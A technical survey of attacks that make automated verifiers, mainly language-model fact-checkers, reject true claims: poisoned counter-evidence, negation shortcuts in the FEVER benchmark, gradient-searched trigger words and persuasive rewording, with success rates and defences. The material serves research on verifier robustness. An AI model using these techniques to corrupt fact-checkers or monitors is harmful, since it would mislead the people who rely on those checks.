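# Attacks that make automated verifiers reject true claims

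## What a false rejection is and who gains from one

An automated verifier is a computer system that decides whether to accept a claim, answer, message or image. Examples include fact-checking programs, spam filters, detectors of machine-made images and exam-marking programs. A false rejection happens when a verifier rejects something true, correct, authentic or harmless. Attackers can cause false rejections, but most research on attacking verifiers deals with the opposite error, false acceptance, in which a verifier accepts a lie or a harmful message.

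During the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon asked the public for donations to cover sick leave for its contractors and seasonal staff. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) used this true claim to show how an attacker might get it marked false. They had a language model write five short pieces of counter-evidence. One cites official company statements denying the appeal. Another attributes the statement that Amazon drew on its existing benefit programmes to a report by a workers' rights organisation, and a third attributes the workers' better access to health care to wider insurance coverage. The other two allege that the help went only to full-time corporate employees and that internal audits found no evidence of a donation campaign. All five read like ordinary reporting, and an automated fact-checker that relies on them has grounds to call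 the claim false.

### From claim to verdict

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a fact-checking system into four stages. The system first picks out a claim that is specific and important enough to check. It then searches a collection of documents, or the open web, for relevant evidence. Next it compares the claim with that evidence and issues a verdict. Some systems finish with a short justification explaining how the evidence led to the verdict.

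The Amazon sentences affect the search stage. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences on similar subjects, and the system fetches the sentences whose lists are closest to the claim's. Closeness is a poor guide to truth, so a sentence denying that Amazon asked for donations can rank as high as one confirming it. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes newer systems that split a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers. A lie about the whole claim does less damage to these systems, because a search on a narrower question may not find it.

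FEVER, a widely used benchmark of more than 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia, has three labels. "Supported" means the evidence backs the claim, "refuted" means the evidence contradicts it, and "not enough information" means the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A system that gives this last label abstains rather than accepting or refuting the claim.

### Two errors with confusing names

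Leaving abstention aside, a verifier's decision has four possible outcomes.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is true, correct, authentic or harmless** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Item is false, wrong, forged or harmful** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Researchers agree on these outcomes but name them differently. A monitor is a verifier that watches messages or actions and flags or blocks those it judges harmful, so its "positive" is an alarm. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) counts a false positive when a system classes a normal event as an intrusion. A grader is a program or model that marks answers right or wrong, either to evaluate a model or to reward it during training, and its "positive" is a pass mark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) defines a false positive as a reward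 for a wrong answer and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. Rejecting something good is therefore a false positive in a paper on spam filters and a false negative in a paper on mathematics graders.

Even this rule of thumb sometimes fails. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tests models that check solutions to exam questions, yet it calls the rejection of a correct solution a false positive. The label also covers wrong solutions that the verifier rejects for a wrong reason. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the baseline run has 82 false positives among 198 verdicts. The paper's other figures imply that only 26 of these were false rejections and the other 56 were wrong solutions.

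*VerifierBench* (2026) uses the plain term "false rejection", which avoids this problem. The false rejection rate is the share of items the verifier rejects out of all those it should accept.

### What counts as a successful attack

Verifiers make false rejections with nobody attacking them, so a definition of the attack has to isolate what the attacker changed. Write x for the item, E for the evidence the verifier consults (if any) and V for the verifier itself. The attacker alters at least one of the three, giving x′, E′ and V′. The attack succeeds when all of these hold:

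- x deserves acceptance;
- V accepts x on evidence E;
- x′ still deserves acceptance;
- V′ rejects x′ on evidence E′.

Requiring that the verifier accept a claim before the attack excludes its ordinary failures from the count, and these can be numerous. *VerifierBench* examined checking programs written by language models. Between 87.9 and 96.0 percent of each model's false rejections came from programs that failed every test case for their task, good and bad alike. Those rejections can't be attributed to an attacker. In their experiments, He and colleagues apply the same rule. They attacked one fact-checker only on the 269 of their benchmark's 500 claims that it had correctly supported or refuted beforehand.

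It is easy to ensure that a claim's truth has not changed when the attacker leaves the claim alone. *GPE* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned evidence, keeps each claim and its correct label fixed while varying the share of misleading documents, so differences in accuracy come from the documents and not from harder claims. When the attacker rewords the claim, researchers must check that the edit is meaning-preserving, which means that it leaves the claim's truth unchanged, and some of their tests are stricter than others. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had annotators judge 690 rewritten claims against the evidence without seeing the originals, then dropped the rewriting techniques that too often changed the correct verdict. Among the techniques they kept, fewer than 1.5 percent of rewrites turned a true claim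 false or a false one true. *AtomEval* (2026) is stricter and requires the rewrite to express the same proposition. A rewrite that makes a true claim vaguer but keeps it true would pass the annotators' check but fail this one.

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of targeted items that the verifier judged correctly beforehand. It measures false rejections only if all of those items are true. Leite and colleagues separate the two directions, calling a flip from true to false "sabotage" and a flip from false to true "evasion". *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of reworded claims, gives a single figure for both directions, as do He and colleagues. A pooled figure doesn't show how many true claims were rejected. If an attacker targets 100 claims, half of them true, and succeeds on 30, the number of true claims rejected could be anything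 from 0 to 30, or from 0 to 60 percent of the true ones.

An abstention does not count as a rejection under this definition. A fact-checker that moves from "supported" to "not enough information" no longer supports a true claim, but it has not called the claim false. He and colleagues report two scores that show the size of the difference, though both combine true and false claims. When they planted documents amounting to 1 percent of the clean evidence, a fact-checker named DEFAME reversed its verdict on 42.4 percent of claims and gave a wrong verdict of any kind on 55.8 percent. The 13.4-point gap consists of verdicts such as insufficient or conflicting evidence.

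In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) give another reason to treat abstentions separately. When they disguised or rewrote the sentences a fact-checker needed, it usually returned "not enough information". Without the relevant sentences, that verdict is reasonable, even though the claim is true. In their tests, planting false evidence seldom worked on supported claims.

The effect of an abstention depends on what happens next. The spam filter SpamBayes labels some messages "unsure", and Barreno and colleagues group these messages with accepted mail because the user still sees them. On a website that published only supported claims, an abstention would keep a true claim off the site just as a refutation would.

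### Where the attacker gets in

An attacker can alter the claim's wording, the evidence or the verifier's training. Ou and colleagues alter the wording by replacing familiar words with rare ones, referring to people by description instead of by name, or using double negatives. They argue that this is the most practical method because the attacker only needs to be able to submit a claim, whereas controlling the evidence is often unrealistic.

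He and colleagues disagree about evidence poisoning, which means planting misleading documents where a verifier will retrieve them. They point out that many verifiers retrieve from the open web, and their benchmark draws on 397,491 sources, including platforms where users post their own material. Their argument looks like the stronger one for false rejections. Someone who wants a lie accepted can word it freely, but an attacker who wants a rival's true statement rejected did not write it, and must either repeat it in altered words or leave it alone and plant evidence against it.

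Attacks on training corrupt the material from which the verifier learns. The Amazon sentences are partly an attack of this kind, because Qazi and colleagues added them only to the training evidence and then tested the verifier on clean evidence. Training can also create a weakness without an attacker. A verifier may learn a shortcut, a surface feature such as a negation word that predicts the right label in the training data without being a reason for it. An attacker can later exploit the shortcut through wording.

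### Integrity and availability attacks

Well before fact-checkers ran on language models, computer security had a name for attacks that block good items. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on learning systems such as intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for break-ins. It distinguished causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not, and targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones. It also classified attacks by the harm they do. An integrity attack lets bad items through as normal, while an availability attack makes the system unusable.

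Their original definition of an availability attack covered any attack that caused so many errors, of both kinds, that the system became effectively useless. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues narrowed it to denial of service, "usually via false positives", meaning benign items that the system blocks. A false rejection attack is an availability attack in this later sense, although an attack on a single message may not disrupt service for anyone else.

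The 2010 paper illustrates an availability attack on training with a "rogue filter". The attacker sends messages that mix spam with ordinary words, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. In the paper's example of an availability attack that leaves training alone, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This example involves no wrong verdict by the filter. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this second kind on the learning component itself, and suspected that attackers who wanted to deny service had easier ways to do it. Attackers have since gained ways to target the learning component by rewording claims or planting evidence for retrieval, both of which can work against a verifier that has finished training.

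### Who gains

In fact-checking, the most natural motive is to discredit a rival. He et al. describe an attacker who selects a candidate's statements from a presidential debate and manipulates the verdicts on them to sway voters. A refutation from an apparently neutral fact-checker probably does more harm than an accusation from an opponent. He et al. add that refuting true claims undermines confidence in factual reporting generally.

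An attacker can use false rejections to censor, which works even if no one notices. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues gave the example of a merchant who wants a security system to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store. An attacker can also train a spam filter to block one particular email, and the sender and recipient may not notice for some time that it is missing.

An attacker may cause false rejections to make people stop trusting the verifier. Barreno and colleagues (2006) raise the possibility that an attacker could make an intrusion detector reject so many legitimate connections that the administrator switches it off. The attacker could then break in by ordinary means without the detector checking the connection.

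When people review a verifier's rejections, each false rejection also takes up someone's time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with language models, shows that this happens even without an attacker. One model checks the mathematics for flaws, and some of its objections are mistaken, such as demands for needless generality. A person has to separate these from the valid objections, and the author did not measure how reliably that sorting works. An attacker who could increase the number of mistaken objections would take up more of the reviewers' time and might lead them to dismiss valid objections too. The time spent on false rejections depends on the verifier's threshold and on the base rate, the share of incoming items that are actually false or harmful.

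These motives come mostly from threat models, in which researchers describe what an attacker might want. But Abdelnabi and Fritz list real cases of people deleting incriminating information and mentions of political scandals from Wikipedia. An automated fact-checker that relied on those pages would lose its evidence for true claims.

### How the field sorts its attacks

Liu and colleagues survey 53 attacks on fact-checking systems. Of these, 38 manipulate the claim, 13 manipulate the evidence, and two construct both together. The survey classifies the attacks by the stage they disrupt, either the search for evidence or the verdict, and by the size of the edit, which ranges from single characters swapped for look-alike symbols, through changed words and sentences, to whole articles. Liu and colleagues also considered other criteria, including the attacker's access to the model and whether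 an edit preserves meaning, but judged that papers report these too unevenly to organise the field around them.

The survey does not classify attacks by direction of error, so a reader has to infer it from the descriptions of individual attacks. One attack inserts triggers, which are words or short strings that change a model's verdict on many different inputs. It is particularly effective at causing false rejections, by turning "supported" into "refuted". Another paraphrases the evidence to leave out the crucial detail, which makes the model abstain on both supported and refuted claims. A third causes false acceptances by generating supporting evidence for claims that should not be accepted. The survey also reports that existing defences address only 13 of the 53 attacks, but this count does not show how many of those defences protect true claims.

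Some studies exclude false rejections by design. *AtomEval* attacks only claims that the evidence refutes, so a verifier could pass its tests and still be easy to trick into rejecting true claims.

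## Negation words in the FEVER benchmark

Many automated verifiers are trained on FEVER, whose false claims contain far more negation than its true ones. A verifier trained on FEVER can learn to treat phrases like "did not" as signs of falsehood, which makes it more likely to reject a true claim that contains such a phrase, regardless of the evidence.

### How negations got into the false claims

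A team of 50 annotators built the *FEVER* benchmark in two stages (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). In the first, an annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote simple true claims based on it. The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, swapping in something similar, swapping in something dissimilar, making it more specific or making it more general. In the guidelines' example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK before" by negation and "Barack Obama visited France" by substitution. In the second stage, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim using Wikipedia.

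Annotators started from true claims, so their negations were usually false. They rarely had reason to negate a false claim, which would have produced a true claim containing a negation. In trials, most annotators struggled to write any negation beyond adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues made the interface highlight alterations that contained the word. This may have pushed annotators towards other negative phrases, since "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" are also typical of the refuted claims. For *FAVIQ*, Park, Min and colleagues (2022) read 30 random refuted claims from FEVER and found that 30 percent relied on explicit negation. One was that the film *Southpaw* "hasn't been released yet", although it came out in 2015.

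### Verdicts without evidence

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, could be trained to label FEVER claims from their wording alone. It scored 61.7 percent on the development set, a separate set of claims for testing. Always giving the same label would score 33.3 percent, because the three labels are equally common in that set. NSMN, the leading system in the first FEVER competition, scored 69.7 percent with evidence.

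BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so some of its correct answers might have come from that training. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained a different claim-only classifier starting from random word representations, which carry no outside knowledge. It scored 54.1 percent, compared with 57.3 percent when it started from representations learned from other text. World knowledge seems to explain only a small part of the result.

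Verifiers still score higher with evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that was given only the claim scored 61.5 percent on three labels and 79.1 percent on "supported" and "refuted" alone. A version that was also given evidence scored 88.9 and 92.2 percent.

To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of neighbouring words by local mutual information (LMI):

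LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase and l is a label. The first factor, p(w, l), is the number of times w occurs in claims with label l, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases in the dataset. The second factor compares the label's share among occurrences of w with its share overall. Ranking by p(l | w) alone would favour rare phrases, such as one that occurs only twice, both times in refuted claims. Multiplying by p(w, l) favours phrases that are both common and strongly associated with the label.

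| Phrase | Refuted share, training | Refuted share, development | LMI in training (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% | 1,478 |
| yet to | 90% | 96% | 721 |
| refused to | 87% | 97% | 638 |
| failed to | 88% | 96% | 613 |
| unable to | 88% | 95% | 369 |

Only about 20 percent of all training claims are refuted, so a claim containing any of these phrases is at least four times as likely to be refuted as the average training claim. "Yet to" is a more reliable cue than "did not" but has half the LMI because it is less common. Supported claims also have cues, but they are weaker. In training, 90 percent of claims containing the pair "least one", as in "at least one", are supported, but the pair's LMI is only 269 millionths.

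### How much evidence "failed to" demands

Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won Wimbledon in July 2019. Suppose a verifier that has learned FEVER's frequencies exactly checks the sentence in June 2019, when it was still true. In FEVER, 88 percent of claims with "failed to" are refuted. Even if the other 12 percent were all supported, the odds against the claim would be 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.3 to 1.

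By Bayes' rule, the verifier should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a strength of 7.3 would only bring the odds to even. To be 90 percent sure that the claim is true (odds of 9 to 1), the verifier would need evidence with a strength of 9 × 7.3, or about 66.

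An ordinary claim starts with odds of 2.7 to 1 in its favour, because FEVER's training set has 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones. Evidence with a strength of 7.3 raises those odds to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. The same evidence would leave the verifier undecided about the Halep claim.

Strong evidence for a negative claim can also be hard to find. A biography usually lists the titles a player has won, so the reader has to infer that the player did not win a title from its absence in the list.

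The calculation gives only a rough sense of how large the handicap could be, because real verifiers don't apply Bayes' rule to phrase counts, and a neural network may learn to ignore a phrase when the evidence is clear. Using the 88 percent is sensible on FEVER itself, but it becomes a mistake on claims from sources where people use "failed to" in true statements more often.

### The symmetric test set

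Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which the wording of a claim gives nothing away. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact, inventing evidence where necessary. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four cases:

| | Evidence: Aristotle joined Plato's Academy in Athens | Invented evidence: Aristotle never visited Athens |
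|---|---|---|
| **"Aristotle spent time in Athens"** | Supported | Refuted |
| **"Aristotle did not visit Athens"** | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a verifier that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance. Schuster and colleagues expanded 239 claim-evidence pairs that NSMN had judged correctly into 956. Two people checked 285 of these and agreed with the intended labels 94 percent of the time.

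NSMN scored 81.8 percent on the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development set but only 58.7 percent on the newly generated pairs, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. A version of BERT given the evidence fell from 86.2 to 58.3 percent.

These overall accuracies combine two kinds of error. A verifier that followed the negation cue would wrongly reject "Aristotle did not visit Athens" when the evidence supported it, and wrongly accept "Aristotle spent time in Athens" when the evidence refuted it. Schuster and colleagues do not split their results by label. If NSMN's score covers all 717 new pairs, the model made about 296 errors. The evidence supported the claim in 379 of those 717 pairs, so the model's false rejection rate could then have been anywhere from 0 to 78 percent.

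### Re-weighting the training data

A large symmetric training set would have been too expensive, so Schuster and colleagues changed how much each existing example counts. In their method, example i has weight 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive. The bias of phrase j towards label c is the weighted share of the claims containing j that have label c:

bⱼᶜ = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over claims with phrase j and label c ÷ Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all claims with phrase j

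An algorithm chooses weights for the training claims that minimise the sum of every phrase's largest bias, plus a penalty for large weights, so true claims containing "did not" count for more during training. The re-weighting cut the refuted share for "did not" from 83 to 35 percent and for "failed to" from 88 to 33 percent, both close to an even split among the three labels.

The benefit was small. BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3 to 61.6 percent, while its accuracy on the original development data fell from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. ESIM, an older type of network, gained 3.4 points on the new pairs and lost 4.8 on the original data. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the development data contains the same cues and a verifier that stops using them loses the accuracy they provided.

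A later and more effective method, described in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), trains a claim-only model alongside the main one. One version, called product of experts, multiplies the two models' predictions during training, so the main model learns little from examples whose labels can be predicted from the claim alone. According to a comparison in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), this version raised accuracy on the symmetric test from 56.5 to 66.3 percent and lowered it on the original data by only 1.5 points. These figures also combine both kinds of error.

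### Turning the pattern into an attack

An attacker who knows the training data can write claims that go against its patterns. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues did this in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), using 61 handwritten rules for FEVER's most common sentence forms. Nineteen rules reworded a claim without changing its label, 19 added a simple negation and 23 added a more complex one. One rule turned the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into the true claim "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". (D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it.) Other attacks search automatically for trigger words instead of relying on a person to spot the patterns.

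To compare attacks, Thorne and colleagues defined potency:

Potency(a) = cₐ × the average over all systems s of (1 − f(s, a))

Here f(s, a) is system s's score on the claims from attack a. A system earns credit for a claim only if it gives the right label and, for a supported or refuted claim, finds the right evidence. The factor cₐ is the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical and correctly labelled, so nonsensical claims add little to an attack's score. A companion measure, resilience, is a system's average score across attacks, with more weight on attacks that produce more correct claims.

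The handwritten rules were the most potent attack, at 56.5 percent. An automatic paraphrasing attack caused slightly more errors, but only 34 percent of its claims were correct, which cut its potency to 22.3 percent. Unmodified FEVER claims had a potency of 43.5 percent because the systems already made many mistakes, so the rules added about 13 points. Resilience ranged from 22.3 percent for the weakest baseline to 58.7 percent for a system based on a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. NSMN scored 51.1 percent.

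The rules became the baseline in a follow-up contest, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. The rules had a potency of 49.7 percent, and all three qualifying entries scored higher. The strongest entry, at 66.8 percent, combined claims from a language model with claims written by hand.

Neither measure separates false rejections from other errors. In the first study, Thorne and colleagues report that Enhanced ESIM labelled most of the altered claims "supported", which would produce false acceptances, while the transformer system mostly abstained. Every system except Enhanced ESIM lost more accuracy on the negated claims than on the reworded ones. Thorne and colleagues suggest that the systems relied on another shortcut, word overlap, in which a claim looks supported if it shares many words with the evidence.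 On a true negated claim, this shortcut makes acceptance more likely, while the negation cue makes rejection more likely.

The Bullitt example also differs from a false rejection attack as defined earlier, because it turns a false claim into a different, true one. To exploit the cue against an existing true claim, an attacker would rephrase the claim without changing its meaning, for example from "has never won" to "has yet to win". True denials look like especially easy targets because they already contain a negation.

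### Datasets without the cue

Researchers later tried to remove the cue from the data itself. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built VitaminC from more than 100,000 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. Where possible, annotators wrote two claims for each edit, one supported only by the old sentence and one supported only by the new sentence. The dataset pairs each claim with both sentences, so a verifier has to use the evidence to choose the right label.

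When the evidence changed in this way, a model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in just 56 percent of cases. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86 percent. Its accuracy on the symmetric test also rose from 81.2 to 91.6 percent, while its accuracy on FEVER fell by less than a percentage point, a much better tradeoff than re-weighting gave.

Park and colleagues built their dataset, FAVIQ, without having annotators alter sentences. They drew instead on ambiguous questions that people had typed into Google. Someone who asks when the first *Fast and Furious* film was "created" might mean when it was filmed (2000) or released (2001). Swapping the answers gives the false claim that it was filmed in 2001, which needs no negation. A claim-only model that scored 79 percent on FEVER scored 51.3 percent on FAVIQ's main test set, where guessing would score 50. The best model with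 evidence reached only 64.9 percent. The phrases that best predict a claim's label in FAVIQ include no obvious negations, so a verifier trained on it should not learn the negation shortcut, but it may also see few true negated claims.

Some newer datasets still create false claims by negating true ones. *SciClaimHunt* (2025), a collection of scientific claims, did this partly by asking a language model for "strong negations that are surely false". *CaseFacts* (2026), a legal dataset, also uses negation but tells the model not to simply insert "not". The resulting false claims were longer than the true ones and full of conditions such as "unless", which would have made them easy to spot. A language model then rewrote them as short general principles in the style of the true ones.

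### Language models and true negated claims

Newer verifiers are often general language models that were not trained specifically on FEVER. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether they reject true negated statements. The researchers took statements from existing tests of hallucination detection, in which a model decides whether a text contains made-up or incorrect content. They had GPT-4o add one "not" to each statement so that true statements became false and false ones true. After automatic and manual checks, 1,950 statements remained.

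Seo and colleagues do split some of their results by label. The largest group has 1,200 negated statements, half of them true. Their counts of correct verdicts give these rates:

| Model | True negated statements not accepted | False negated statements correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 78% |

The first column may include a few unusable replies. All four models rejected negated statements at high rates. None was much better than chance at telling the true ones from the false ones, and two were worse. Before negation, their overall accuracy on this group was 52 to 74 percent. Showing the models more worked examples or asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help.

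The size of the change in false rejections is less certain. Seo and colleagues' counts for Mistral before negation add up to 840 correct verdicts, while their accuracy table implies 756. The counts after negation match the table. A model might also reject some true statements because they are poor answers. Saying that a musician is not a chef, for example, does not answer a question about which industry the musician works in. All four models are also small by current standards.

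Larger and newer models still have trouble with negation in other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models a question and then its negated form, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models that answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 86.6 percent overall on a test of logical consistency but only 50 percent on nested negation.

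A verifier can reject a true negated claim because it overlooks the negation or because it treats negation as a sign of falsehood. A verifier that missed the "not" in the Bullitt sentence would read the claim as naming D'Antoni as director and reject it. It would also accept false negated claims, whereas a verifier that treats negation as a sign of falsehood would reject them. Mistral rejected 96 percent of the false negated statements in Seo and colleagues' test, so overlooking "not" can't be its main problem.

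Recent models may do much better when they have complete evidence. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gave models full court opinions and asked them to check claims about what the courts had decided. The models accepted 97.8 percent of supported claims and called only 2.0 percent refuted. They more often accepted claims they should not have, marking as supported 15.4 percent of the claims that the opinion did not address. The rates for supported claims do not separate out claims that contain a negation, so they don't show how often the models reject true claims of that kind.

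## Rewording a true claim so that a fact-checker refutes it

An attacker can sometimes make a fact-checker refute a true claim by adding a single word, so the claim does not need to contain a suspicious word, such as a negation, beforehand. The attacker can also have a language model rewrite the whole sentence. With either method, the attack fails if the edit makes the claim false, because the fact-checker is then right to refute it.

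### Searching for a trigger word

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) searched for single-word triggers to place in front of a claim. They attacked a version of RoBERTa trained on FEVER and gave it the correct evidence for every supported and refuted claim, so the attack affected only the verdict, not the search for evidence.

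Testing every word in the vocabulary on thousands of claims would be slow, so the method estimates which words are worth trying. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The attacker defines a loss L, which is low when the model gives the verdict the attacker wants, such as "refuted". The gradient of L shows how quickly the loss changes as each number in the trigger's embedding changes. Starting with the word "a" as the trigger, the method averages this gradient over many claims and estimates the effect of replacing "a" with another word w:

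Estimated change in L = (e_w − e_a) · ∇L

Here e_w and e_a are the embeddings of the two words, ∇L is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, "a" was at (0, 0) and the gradient was (2, −1). Switching to a word at (−3, 1) would lower the loss by about 7, while switching to a word at (1, 1) would raise it by about 1, so the method would choose the first word.

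This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear around the current word, so it can be poor for a word with a very different embedding. The method therefore puts the best word in place, recalculates the gradient and searches again. Atanasova and colleagues made three passes over the data and kept up to ten triggers for each change of verdict. A run took about half an hour.

The attacker needs some model's gradients, but not necessarily the target's. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the gradients of two natural language inference models to find triggers, then tested them on a third, whose accuracy fell the most. Such models decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.4 percent of entailed sentences as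 contradictions. The best triggers for making models mislabel contradictions cut accuracy by only about 10 to 20 percent.

Atanasova and colleagues found a similar imbalance in fact-checking. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (how often a label is right when the model gives it) with recall (what share of the claims that deserve the label get it).

| Verdict the attacker wants | F1 without a trigger | F1 with triggers | F1 with triggers chosen to preserve meaning |
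|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | .938 | .060 | .702 |
| Supported → not enough information | .938 | .611 | .717 |
| Refuted → supported | .846 | .749 | .778 |
| Refuted → not enough information | .846 | .715 | .779 |

Each score with triggers is an average over the top triggers for that row. Judging by the middle column, it looks far easier to make the model reject true claims than accept false ones.

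### When the new verdict is right

The three strongest triggers for changing a verdict from "supported" to "refuted" were "only", "nothing" and "nobody". Adding "only" to the front of the true claim "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" makes it false, because other places are major tourist destinations too. Adding "nobody" usually produces a sentence with no clear meaning. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) gives the example "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor", which a model labelled a contradiction of a sentence about a woman buying food. A reader who tried to make sense of it might well call it a contradiction too.

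Atanasova and colleagues suspected that their best triggers succeeded partly by reversing the claims' meaning. The F1 of .060 therefore does not show that the model rejected nearly all true claims, since many of the claims were no longer true when the model judged them.

Negation can't explain the whole imbalance, though, because it also appears with random words that don't negate anything. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), the word "sisters" cut accuracy on entailed sentences from 91 to 0.6 percent, while "talents" cut accuracy on contradictions only from 80 to 67 percent.

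False rejections are easier to cause than false acceptances, probably because a claim counts as supported only if the evidence backs all of it. Adding a detail that the evidence does not mention can stop a true claim from being labeled supported, while a false claim usually stays false after an addition because the false part is still there. The same rule means that many of the edits that cause these rejections make the claim untrue or unsupported.

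To find triggers that preserve meaning, Atanasova and colleagues added a second model that scores how similar two sentences are. The search looked for words that changed the verdict and kept the similarity score high, weighting these goals 0.6 and 0.4. Average F1 on supported claims pushed towards "refuted" rose from .060 to .702.

Even this figure includes some claims that the trigger made false. The strongest remaining trigger was "never", which cut F1 to .048 despite the similarity requirement. If the average covers ten triggers, the other nine average about .77. That is a drop of .16 from the score without a trigger, compared with .07 for refuted claims pushed towards "supported". The imbalance remains, but it is much smaller than the drop from .938 to .060 suggests.

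Atanasova and colleagues also had GPT-2, an early language model, write complete sentences containing the triggers. Two people labelled each sentence against the evidence, and a third settled disagreements. On sentences with the meaning-preserving triggers, the fact-checker's F1 was similar for supported claims (.617) and refuted ones (.642). It misclassified, for example, "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", although the evidence contained almost the same statement.

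These results come from only 67 supported and 28 refuted claims, and the two annotators often disagreed about the labels. GPT-2 also wrote new claims from the evidence instead of rewording existing ones. For supported claims, the scores do not separate wrong refutations from abstentions.

### Testing whether a true claim stays true

A similarity score is a weak test of whether a rewrite is faithful to the original claim, because a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. A better test is whether the original claim entails the rewrite, since anything a true claim entails is also true. "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" entails "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize", so a fact-checker that accepts the first sentence and refutes the second has made a false rejection.

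A rewrite that entails a true claim can still be false, so entailment in this direction is not enough. For example, "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, both for chemistry" entails the original claim but is false because one of her prizes was for physics. An attack on a false claim does require entailment in this direction, because a rewrite that entails a false claim must also be false.

A study that attacks both true and false claims therefore needs either a different minimum test for each or one strict test that requires entailment in both directions. It also needs to report results for true and false claims separately, because a weak test can inflate one kind of error more than the other.

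### Persuasive wording

Leite and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of false rejections from rewording, reporting results for true and false claims separately. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite each claim using 15 persuasion techniques, such as turning it into a slogan, appealing to patriotism or making it vague. The fact-checker was a version of RoBERTa that could answer only "true" or "false".

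The table shows how often a rewrite reversed a correct verdict. "Random" means a technique chosen at random, and "worst" means the most damaging of the 15 rewrites for each claim. FEVEROUS is a related benchmark whose claims are longer and whose evidence includes tables.

| Fact-checker and attack | True claims called false | False claims called true |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, no evidence, random | 21.7% | 30.6% |
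| FEVER, correct evidence, random | 39.2% | 7.0% |
| FEVER, correct evidence, worst | 100% | 75.9% |
| FEVEROUS, correct evidence, random | 44.9% | 3.9% |
| FEVEROUS, correct evidence, worst | 99.9% | 43.4% |

Giving the fact-checker evidence protected it against accepting false claims but made it reject true claims more often. This fits the explanation that every part of a claim needs support. A slogan or an appeal to patriotism adds wording that the evidence does not match, and the fact-checker may treat that mismatch as a reason to answer "false".

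Some of these rejections were probably correct, or at least defensible. Annotators found that about 90 percent of the rewrites from the 15 techniques kept their original label. Most of the others had become too vague or subjective to verify, and the fact-checker could not abstain. Even if it rejected every true FEVER claim whose rewrite did not keep its label, roughly 29 of the 39 percentage points would remain.

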